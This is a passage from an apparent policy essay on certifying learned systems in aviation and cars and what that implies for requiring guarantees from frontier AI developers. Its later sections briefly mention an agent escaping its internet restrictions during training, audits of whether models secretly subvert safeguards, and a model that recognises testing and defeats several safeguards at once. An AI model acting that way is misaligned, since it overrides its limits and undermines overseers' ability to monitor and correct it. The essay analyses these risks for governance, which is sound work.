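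Both regulators are also helping to write an industry standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The joint committee dates from 2019. The first edition covers only models that stop learning before use, train on labelled data and need no more than Level C assurance, according to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The target publication date moved from the end of 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with supporting documents due in mid-2027.

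The FAA's roadmap is a strategy without detailed requirements. The agency settles each case with the applicant and records the agreed evidence in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early one, for a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. It is Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the two sides agreed on how such evidence could show compliance.

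The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants requirements on measurable characteristics of the model, such as expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input. A 1-Lipschitz network has a proven limit on sensitivity, so a verifiable design could save its developer some work in meeting such a requirement. Neither the FAA nor EASA requires a verifiable design, although EASA is exploring formal analysis of networks as acceptable evidence.

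### ACAS Xu

The drone networks that Katz and colleagues checked come from ACAS Xu, a member of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Its designers assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts, then computed the expected penalty of each advisory in each situation. They stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and colleagues, 2016) describes how neural networks trained to imitate the table cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

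Two of the seven inputs take only a few values, nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five for the previous advisory, so there is a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 ReLUs, which makes 13,305 parameters, in line with the 13,000 that Manino lists. Together the 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters, which fill 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

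Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex. They proved for 42 networks that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advisory when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and for one network that it advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches close by from the left. "Clear of conflict" should also never get the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower, but 35 of the 36 networks tested had a counterexample. The property about the score of 1,500 held for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. The tools have since become much faster, and by 2021 the best ones could settle each of the 186 questions in the standard version of the benchmark within minutes.

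These proofs cover the network's answer at one moment. Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on what the pilot does with them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes VerticalCAS, a benchmark for this harder problem in a simplified encounter. Every second, the system issues an advisory about climbing or descending. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, and the aircraft must never be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The benchmark's nine networks have about 1,900 parameters each, a seventh as many as an ACAS Xu network.

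The best-known verified neural networks in aviation, the 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, are a research prototype, and no regulator appears to have approved them for flight. The standard for ACAS Xu that RTCA published in 2020 uses tables, which the engineers kept even though they take more memory. A program can inspect the tables' entries one by one. The FAA's roadmap attributes the "weighted risk models" in ACAS X to machine learning, which can give the wrong impression that neural networks are already flying.

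### What aviation leaves unused

The largest sacrifice is the use of learned components, however well they perform, in systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, such as an airliner's flight controls. These systems need Level A or B software, which for now can't include learned components. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes this limit as deliberate. The head of training at a flight school says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals for human–AI cooperation before 2035, nor for AI that people can't override before 2050. That account is second-hand, and some manufacturers may be planning for earlier dates. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and calls black-box systems unsuitable.

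Models also have to stop learning before they enter service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it flies, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. It treats learning AI as a research topic. EASA doesn't permit learning during certified operation. If conditions change, the developer has to retrain the model offline, gather new evidence and issue an update. A developer who moves the same model to a different computer also has to analyze which earlier evidence still counts.

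Approval covers only the conditions the developer has declared, called the operational design domain. If all the training images for a landing camera show dry runways in daylight, a night landing in the rain falls outside that domain. Defining the domain also takes work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) is largely about doing this for a single learned collision-avoidance component, in more detail than earlier attempts.

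Aircraft also give up computing power. Flight software has to finish on time even in the worst case, and when two processor cores share memory, one program can delay the other by an amount that is hard to bound. For years avionics makers commonly switched off every core but one, which left three quarters of a four-core chip idle. Newer guidance allows several cores if the developer can show that the interference stays within limits. This is harder to show for graphics processors, which run most large networks. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* examines whether graphics processors could meet the agency's hardware and multi-core guidance, and identifies a set of challenges.

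A run-time monitor recovers some of the lost capability. It lets a complex controller run, watches for danger, and switches to a simple fallback that engineers have verified in the usual way. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Its drawback is that the monitor has to switch early. Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay above 500 feet, and the fallback is a pull-up that slows the descent by 8 feet per second every second. If the drone is descending at 50 feet per second, it loses 156 feet before it levels off, plus 50 feet if the monitor needs a second to react. The monitor must therefore switch at 706 feet, even if the learned controller would have levelled off safely at 520. With a fallback half as strong, it would have to switch at about 863 feet.

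*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes something similar for the collision-avoidance networks. The system uses the networks in most situations and a small part of the original table where nobody could show that the networks were safe. This keeps most of the memory saving but works only because the table already exists.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

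Three international standards shape how car makers think about the same problem:

- ISO 26262 (first published in 2011) deals with electronics that malfunction. It sets an integrity level from the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it.
- ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm when nothing has broken, for instance when a camera system works as built and still fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume.
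- ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) extends both to AI components. It asks for safety requirements, managed training data, a reasoned argument that the component is safe, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full ISO standard.

None of these standards requires a formal proof or sets a minimum accuracy for a driving network. In the United States the standards are voluntary, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules that include no test of how well a network drives.

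Under these conditions, companies have put large unverified networks on public roads. In early 2024, Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its supervised driver-assistance system with a network trained on video. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020. Neither company has published a proof that covers its driving networks, which are far too large for today's verifiers to prove a property as broad as safe driving. Their evidence of safety comes from simulation, road testing and crash records.

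Such records can be strong evidence about common kinds of crash. In Waymo's own study, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. Deaths are too rare for a record of that length to give strong evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death, about five times the distance in the Waymo study, to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

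Automated cars give up some capability too, mostly in where and how they may drive. Robotaxis keep to areas that the company has prepared for, and stop or call for remote help when they can't proceed. The first United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, from 2020, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

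The fallbacks have been the weak point. A supervised system relies on an attentive human, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its checks on driver attention might be inadequate. Robotaxis rely on stopping safely. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safe, but the car had misjudged what happened in the collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

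### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Both industries restrict how people may use networks, but neither requires networks designed for verification. They are therefore a better precedent for keeping unproven models out of critical roles than for making developers trade accuracy for a proof. Verifiable designs might become attractive if EASA one day allowed networks at Levels A and B on the basis of proofs, because developers would then be choosing between a slightly worse network and none.

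Aviation can wait partly because it has alternatives. An older algorithm can suggest cruising altitudes, and a table can score collision advisories. No conventional system has the range of a language model that writes software or answers medical questions, so refusing to use one means giving up much more. That is a reason to apply aviation's precedent to each use separately. A hospital could ban an unproven model from setting drug doses and still let it draft letters.

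**Specifications.** Regulators can define in feet what a collision-avoidance system must prevent. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for, which is easy to answer for a cruise-altitude tool. But customers buy a general-purpose model because its uses are open-ended. A narrow operating domain would remove much of its value, and a broad one would be too vague to check.

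One part of aviation practice does apply to frontier AI. EASA told the same conference that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An aircraft maker could then use an unverified language model to write flight software, as long as the software goes through the usual checks. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar. This approach shifts the work from verifying the model to verifying what it produces.

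If a model holds 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations happens about every ten days. At that volume, developers can measure fairly rare failures within weeks, which no aircraft maker can do. But they can do so only after release, and only if somebody notices each failure. An average failure rate also means little when an attacker is searching for inputs that cause failures, whereas flight software mostly has to handle weather and faults.

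The FAA says the designer is responsible for what an AI system does, and warns that treating software like a person blurs this responsibility. The rule is clear because each aircraft part has a declared function. With driver assistance, much of the responsibility stays with the driver, whereas a robotaxi company has no driver to blame. A frontier model often reaches the public through another company's product and then does what a user asks, so when it causes harm, the developer, the other company and the user can plausibly blame one another.

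The comparison is strongest for suppliers. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, and only a few developers can afford to train frontier models, so regulators could audit each of them closely. But while an authority can ground an aircraft type, it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

**Product cycles.** When aviation's joint committee on machine learning started work in 2019, GPT-2 was among the leading language models. Seven years later, the first edition of the committee's standard was still a draft, and that draft leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers of language models use routinely. Airliners stay in production for decades, so a standard that takes years to write is still useful when it is finished. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and its developer may update it several times before then. Requiring new evidence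 for every update would either slow the updates or weaken the evidence.

The US and European regulators both accept DO-178C, and a bilateral agreement lets each rely on much of the other's work. They have a strong incentive to cooperate, because airliners cross borders and every country decides which aircraft may enter its airspace. But they haven't agreed on how to assess a trained network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that duplicated approvals could make the technology too expensive to use. In June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews to track their certification work (Ryan 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Frontier AI has no comparable agreement, and a country can't keep out a model as easily as it can an aircraft. If it refuses an unproven model, its residents may still use it over the internet, and its own developers may bear a cost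 that their foreign competitors avoid.

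## What the cost means for requiring guarantees from frontier developers

Aviation regulators can require expensive evidence because no airliner may fly without their approval, but frontier AI developers still mostly decide for themselves what to give up for safety. Researchers call this sacrifice the alignment tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend. A verifiable design imposes such a tax, although robustness or a readable circuit is only a small part of alignment.

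Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Developers can accept it, because someone persuades them or because they agree to do so together. Researchers can also reduce it, by favouring algorithms that are easier to align or by improving existing ones. In the worst case, which Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* calls "Max Tax", an aligned system loses all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Proving a whole frontier model safe is currently in that position, because nobody can do it.

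### Who pays a tax of which size

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts (Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*). A performance tax means that the safer model does worse at some task. He measures it by the extra computation the model needs at the time of use to make up the difference. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers to a tenth of the questions, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which also counts the answer an ordinary model would have written anyway.)

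A development tax covers staff, computation and human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions, is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that work takes the same effort whatever the model's size, so its share of the budget shrinks as models grow. The extra cost of a verifiable design with a constant compute multiplier grows in step with the model, so its share doesn't shrink. The remaining tax is time. OpenAI took nine months to turn GPT-3 into a product that followed instructions, and later about three months to do a similar job because it could reuse data and code.

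A developer will adopt a safer design on its own if the tax is close to zero or negative. InstructGPT is an example, since people preferred answers from even its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A higher tax puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because their customers can switch easily. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and spread less widely, though the products also differed in other ways.

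A common rule solves this problem for moderate taxes. If every developer has to pay the same 10%, none of them loses customers to a less careful rival, and prices rise a little. But a common rule can't make a very large tax affordable. With a thousandfold increase in computation, an answer that costs one cent would cost ten dollars, and most people would stop asking. Some customers might still pay, such as a hospital that would otherwise need an hour of a specialist's time.

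Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do safety research, because they don't compete for customers. If this work would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer could afford. A multiplier of 100, close to the lower end of Gao and colleagues' estimate for weight-sparse models, would make the safety work cost as much as the new model. Leike thinks that even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is to do.

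*Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* describes positions people take in debates about the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make AI safe. Some think alignment isn't hard and incentives are the real problem. Others think the technical problem is still unsolved, and that once researchers solve it, developers will also need either a very low tax or an agreement to accept it. Verifiable language models fit the second position better, because nobody has built one with a useful guarantee at a commercially relevant scale, and the closest candidates need far more computation than ordinary models.

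### From extra compute to years of delay

A compute multiplier can be converted into a delay. Suppose a verifiable design needs m times as much training computation as an ordinary one, and the largest training runs grow by a factor of g every year. After t years, the largest runs are gᵗ times as large as today's. The verifiable design can then match today's best ordinary model once gᵗ equals m, which gives

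delay in years = log(m) / log(g)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. If the verifiable design benefits from both, g is 15. The table gives the delay in years, with a column for much slower growth:

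| Compute multiplier | Growth of 2× a year | Growth of 5× a year | 5× growth and 3× efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

At the end of 2026, a verifiable model with a delay of 2.9 years would match the best ordinary models of early 2024. With a delay of 1.7 years, it would match those of spring 2025.

Competitors are much closer together than that. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months.

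The same formula gives the largest multiplier that such a lead can offset. A four-month lead offsets a multiplier of 1.7 at fivefold annual growth, or 2.5 with the efficiency gains. A one-year lead offsets 5, or 15 with the gains. An American developer a year ahead of its Chinese rivals could therefore adopt a design with a multiplier of 5 and end up level with them, but its American rivals would have overtaken it long before that. With a multiplier of 100, its verifiable model would be weaker than models that people can download for free.

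The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The multiplier stays the same as models grow. Korznikov and colleagues' formula for sparse activations points that way, but it comes from small models. A falling multiplier would shorten the delay, and a rising one would lengthen it.
- The verifiable design keeps improving with size instead of levelling off.
- Better algorithms help both designs equally. Many of the gains come from making dense matrix arithmetic faster, and a design that needs different arithmetic may miss them.
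- Training runs keep growing. If growth fell to twofold a year because chips or electricity ran short, a multiplier of 100 would mean 6.6 years.

The formula also assumes that a developer can buy the computation. If an ordinary training run occupies 100,000 chips for three months, a run with a hundred times the computation needs ten million chips for the same period, far more than any data centre holds. After waiting 2.9 years, the developer could afford the run only by spending that year's whole frontier budget on it. By then, competitors can match the result with a hundredth of the computation, so the developer needs customers who will pay for the guarantee.

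Waiting doesn't remove the cost of running the model either. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary model's, it will still take 100 times as much in three years, although computation may be cheaper by then.

Delays measured in years can also mislead when progress speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If g rises for this reason, the same multiplier means a shorter delay, but the capability gap between the two models doesn't shrink.

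### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the main rules for frontier AI appears to require a mathematical proof of how a model behaves.

- **European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.
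- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act has similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).
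- **Illinois.** SB 315 adds audits.
- **White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Six technology companies signed this in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

These rules regulate what a company does and documents, so it can comply whatever kind of network it uses. OpenAI meets the Californian and European requirements with a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for the Californian law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would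 find hard to game.

The European law could become stricter without new legislation, because it requires developers to evaluate their models with tools that reflect the state of the art. If verification became a standard tool for some property, regulators could start to expect it. Today verification could become standard only for small classifiers.

Developers' own proposals for new laws don't include proofs either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from late November 2026, outlines American legislation with five elements. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with an employee's access. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves AI and tie the pace of development to progress on safety. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National,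 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Authorities could also block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. A proof could be one way to show that safeguards had kept up, but a company would presumably choose the cheapest evidence that the authorities accept.

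### OpenAI's call for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) rethinks how AI developers should use safety cases, drawing on the safety-critical industries where the practice began. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts internal use as deployment.

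In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. The company had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

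The argument has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. The team writes the safety case for a training run.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
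4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, and acknowledged that these requirements slow releases.

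OpenAI has also let in four outside assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is checking four claims about whether models could secretly work against the company:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

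Nobody can currently prove any of these claims mathematically. Some of the evidence is historical, such as records of what models did, and some is statistical. The assessors also depend on what OpenAI lets them see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

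### How much delay companies accept on their own

Voluntary commitments show what companies will give up without being forced. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how leading developers' early safety policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in that case. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had presented itself as the careful developer, so this is strong evidence that competition limits what a company will give up on its own. However, the pledge concerned pausing development, not the choice of a network's design.

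Later in the year, companies did accept some delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The waiting period that Amodei wants to make law is at least four times as long. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authority. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that its September pause had "a real competitive cost".

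Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its announcement, but they had been trading for less than two weeks, and newly listed shares often swing for unrelated reasons.

Amodei calls a delay of six weeks "substantial". By the formula above, that corresponds to a multiplier of only 1.2, or 1.4 with the efficiency gains. Companies have therefore voluntarily accepted delays long enough to offset a design that needs 20–40% more computation. None has accepted anything close to the delay of 1.4 years or more that a multiplier of 10 would cause at fivefold growth.

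### Requiring a proof for the whole model

Governments could require developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before deploying it. A proof would cover the rare inputs that testers miss and attackers look for. The requirement would also give developers a strong reason, which they now lack, to invest in verifiable designs.

To require guarantees, legislators would have to define mathematically what the developer must prove, which nobody can do for a property such as "never helps anyone build a weapon". A narrow property, such as stability under small changes to the input, is easy to define, but proving it would show little about safety. The constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues describe, which gives every input the same label, would satisfy it perfectly.

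Even with a good definition, today's verifiers couldn't handle frontier models. A rule requiring guarantees would therefore ban those models until verification methods improved. Some supporters may want a ban, but legislators should then debate the rule as one. Amodei opposes stopping development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone.

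### Requiring proofs for small, high-stakes components

A narrower rule could require guarantees only for the parts of a system that are small enough to verify and dangerous if they fail. These might include a network that controls a valve or a classifier that screens requests for dangerous information.

Making only a small part of a system verifiable adds little to the cost of the whole, and the rest could stay at the frontier. Suppose a classifier uses a thousandth of the computation of the chatbot it protects. A verifiable version that needs 10 times as much computation would add about 1% to the cost of running the system. One that needs 100 times as much would add about 10%, which is roughly where Leike thinks competitive pressure starts to matter.

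Much of the containment around a model is ordinary software, which people already know how to verify. OpenAI trains its models behind sandboxes (isolated computing environments), virtual machines and network barriers. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, a small expense for a company that spends billions on training. A verified network barrier might have closed the kind of gap that OpenAI's agent exploited in September, if the specification covered every route to the internet.

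A proof covers only the component, so an attacker can look for a way around a verified classifier, for example by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. Developers could also prove only that small changes to a request's wording don't change the classifier's answer, without proving that the answer is right. Regulators would have to decide which components count as high-stakes, and companies would have a reason to define them narrowly or to let the large model make high-stakes decisions instead.

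### Accepting safety cases

Regulators could accept any sound argument that a system is safe enough (a safety case), whatever the system's design. Developers can make such arguments now, using a combination of proofs, tests, monitoring and limits on use. Regulators could also reward verifiable designs this way without requiring them, because a developer who proved one claim in the safety case would need less other evidence for it. For instance, a 1-Lipschitz classifier has a built-in bound on how much its output can change when its input changes.

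The quality of a safety case depends on who judges it, and in OpenAI's procedure the people with a veto work for OpenAI. A team that wants to release its model will also look harder for reasons to think the model is safe than for reasons to doubt it, which is why the dissent report and outside assessors matter.

Safety cases often rely on several safeguards, and the combination can be weaker than it looks. If four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, all four miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. But a model that recognised when people were testing or monitoring it could defeat several safeguards at once. If one hidden ability disabled three of the four, the combined failure rate would be 10%. No proof currently rules out such a shared cause, so a safety case has to argue that it is unlikely.

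### Funding verifiable designs

Governments could also try to reduce the tax, which is Christiano's other approach. Companies have little reason to pay for a method that their rivals could copy, so public money could make a difference. Regulators could get much of the information they lack fairly cheaply. Scaling experiments would show whether the multiplier falls as models grow, and either result would help a government decide what to require.

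Funding alone probably won't make these designs competitive. At fivefold annual growth, each tenfold reduction in the multiplier shortens the delay by 1.4 years. Even cutting the multiplier from 1,000 to 10 would leave a design 1.4 years behind, more than four times as far as open models trail closed ones. A design would need a multiplier of 1.7 or less to trail by no more than open models do.

The money could also speed up frontier development. Researchers developed some weight constraints partly to obtain guarantees, but these constraints have also made ordinary language models more stable to train, and developers can adopt them without the guarantees. Frontier models could also overtake the specialised AI that the money pays for, as they did with much of the specialised AI that ARIA had planned to fund. Open-source tools for writing and checking proofs seem a safer investment, because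 better models make them more useful.

### Making everyone pay

Leike thinks companies in a highly competitive market can't take on a significant tax unless someone enforces universal standards, and companies now make the same argument. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

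The main difficulty is getting every developer to comply. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants companies' voluntary commitments written into law because he thinks a single company abandoning them is enough to endanger the public. But a national law reaches only the companies in its jurisdiction. The United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents after visits by their leaders, but a hotline does not commit either country to rules on how models are built. Even a treaty would not remove the open models that people have already downloaded.

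Amodei would deal with China mainly by widening the American lead. He wants to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft. By the delay formula, a longer lead would leave room for a more expensive design. A two-year lead could cover a multiplier of 25 if growth is fivefold a year. The lead would help only if American companies also agree among themselves, because they are only a few months apart. A longer lead could also tempt them to go faster instead.

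In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and raise each limit only after showing that safeguards are adequate. Under such a limit, verifiable designs would no longer have to keep up with a moving frontier. A design with a multiplier of 100 could reach the limit after 2.9 years if computing power kept growing fivefold a year.

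OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers could use it to compare constrained and ordinary models directly if they tested both on the same text. Newhouse and colleagues' baseline language model has a perplexity of about 27, and their version with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has a perplexity of about 156.

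Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to developers that don't.
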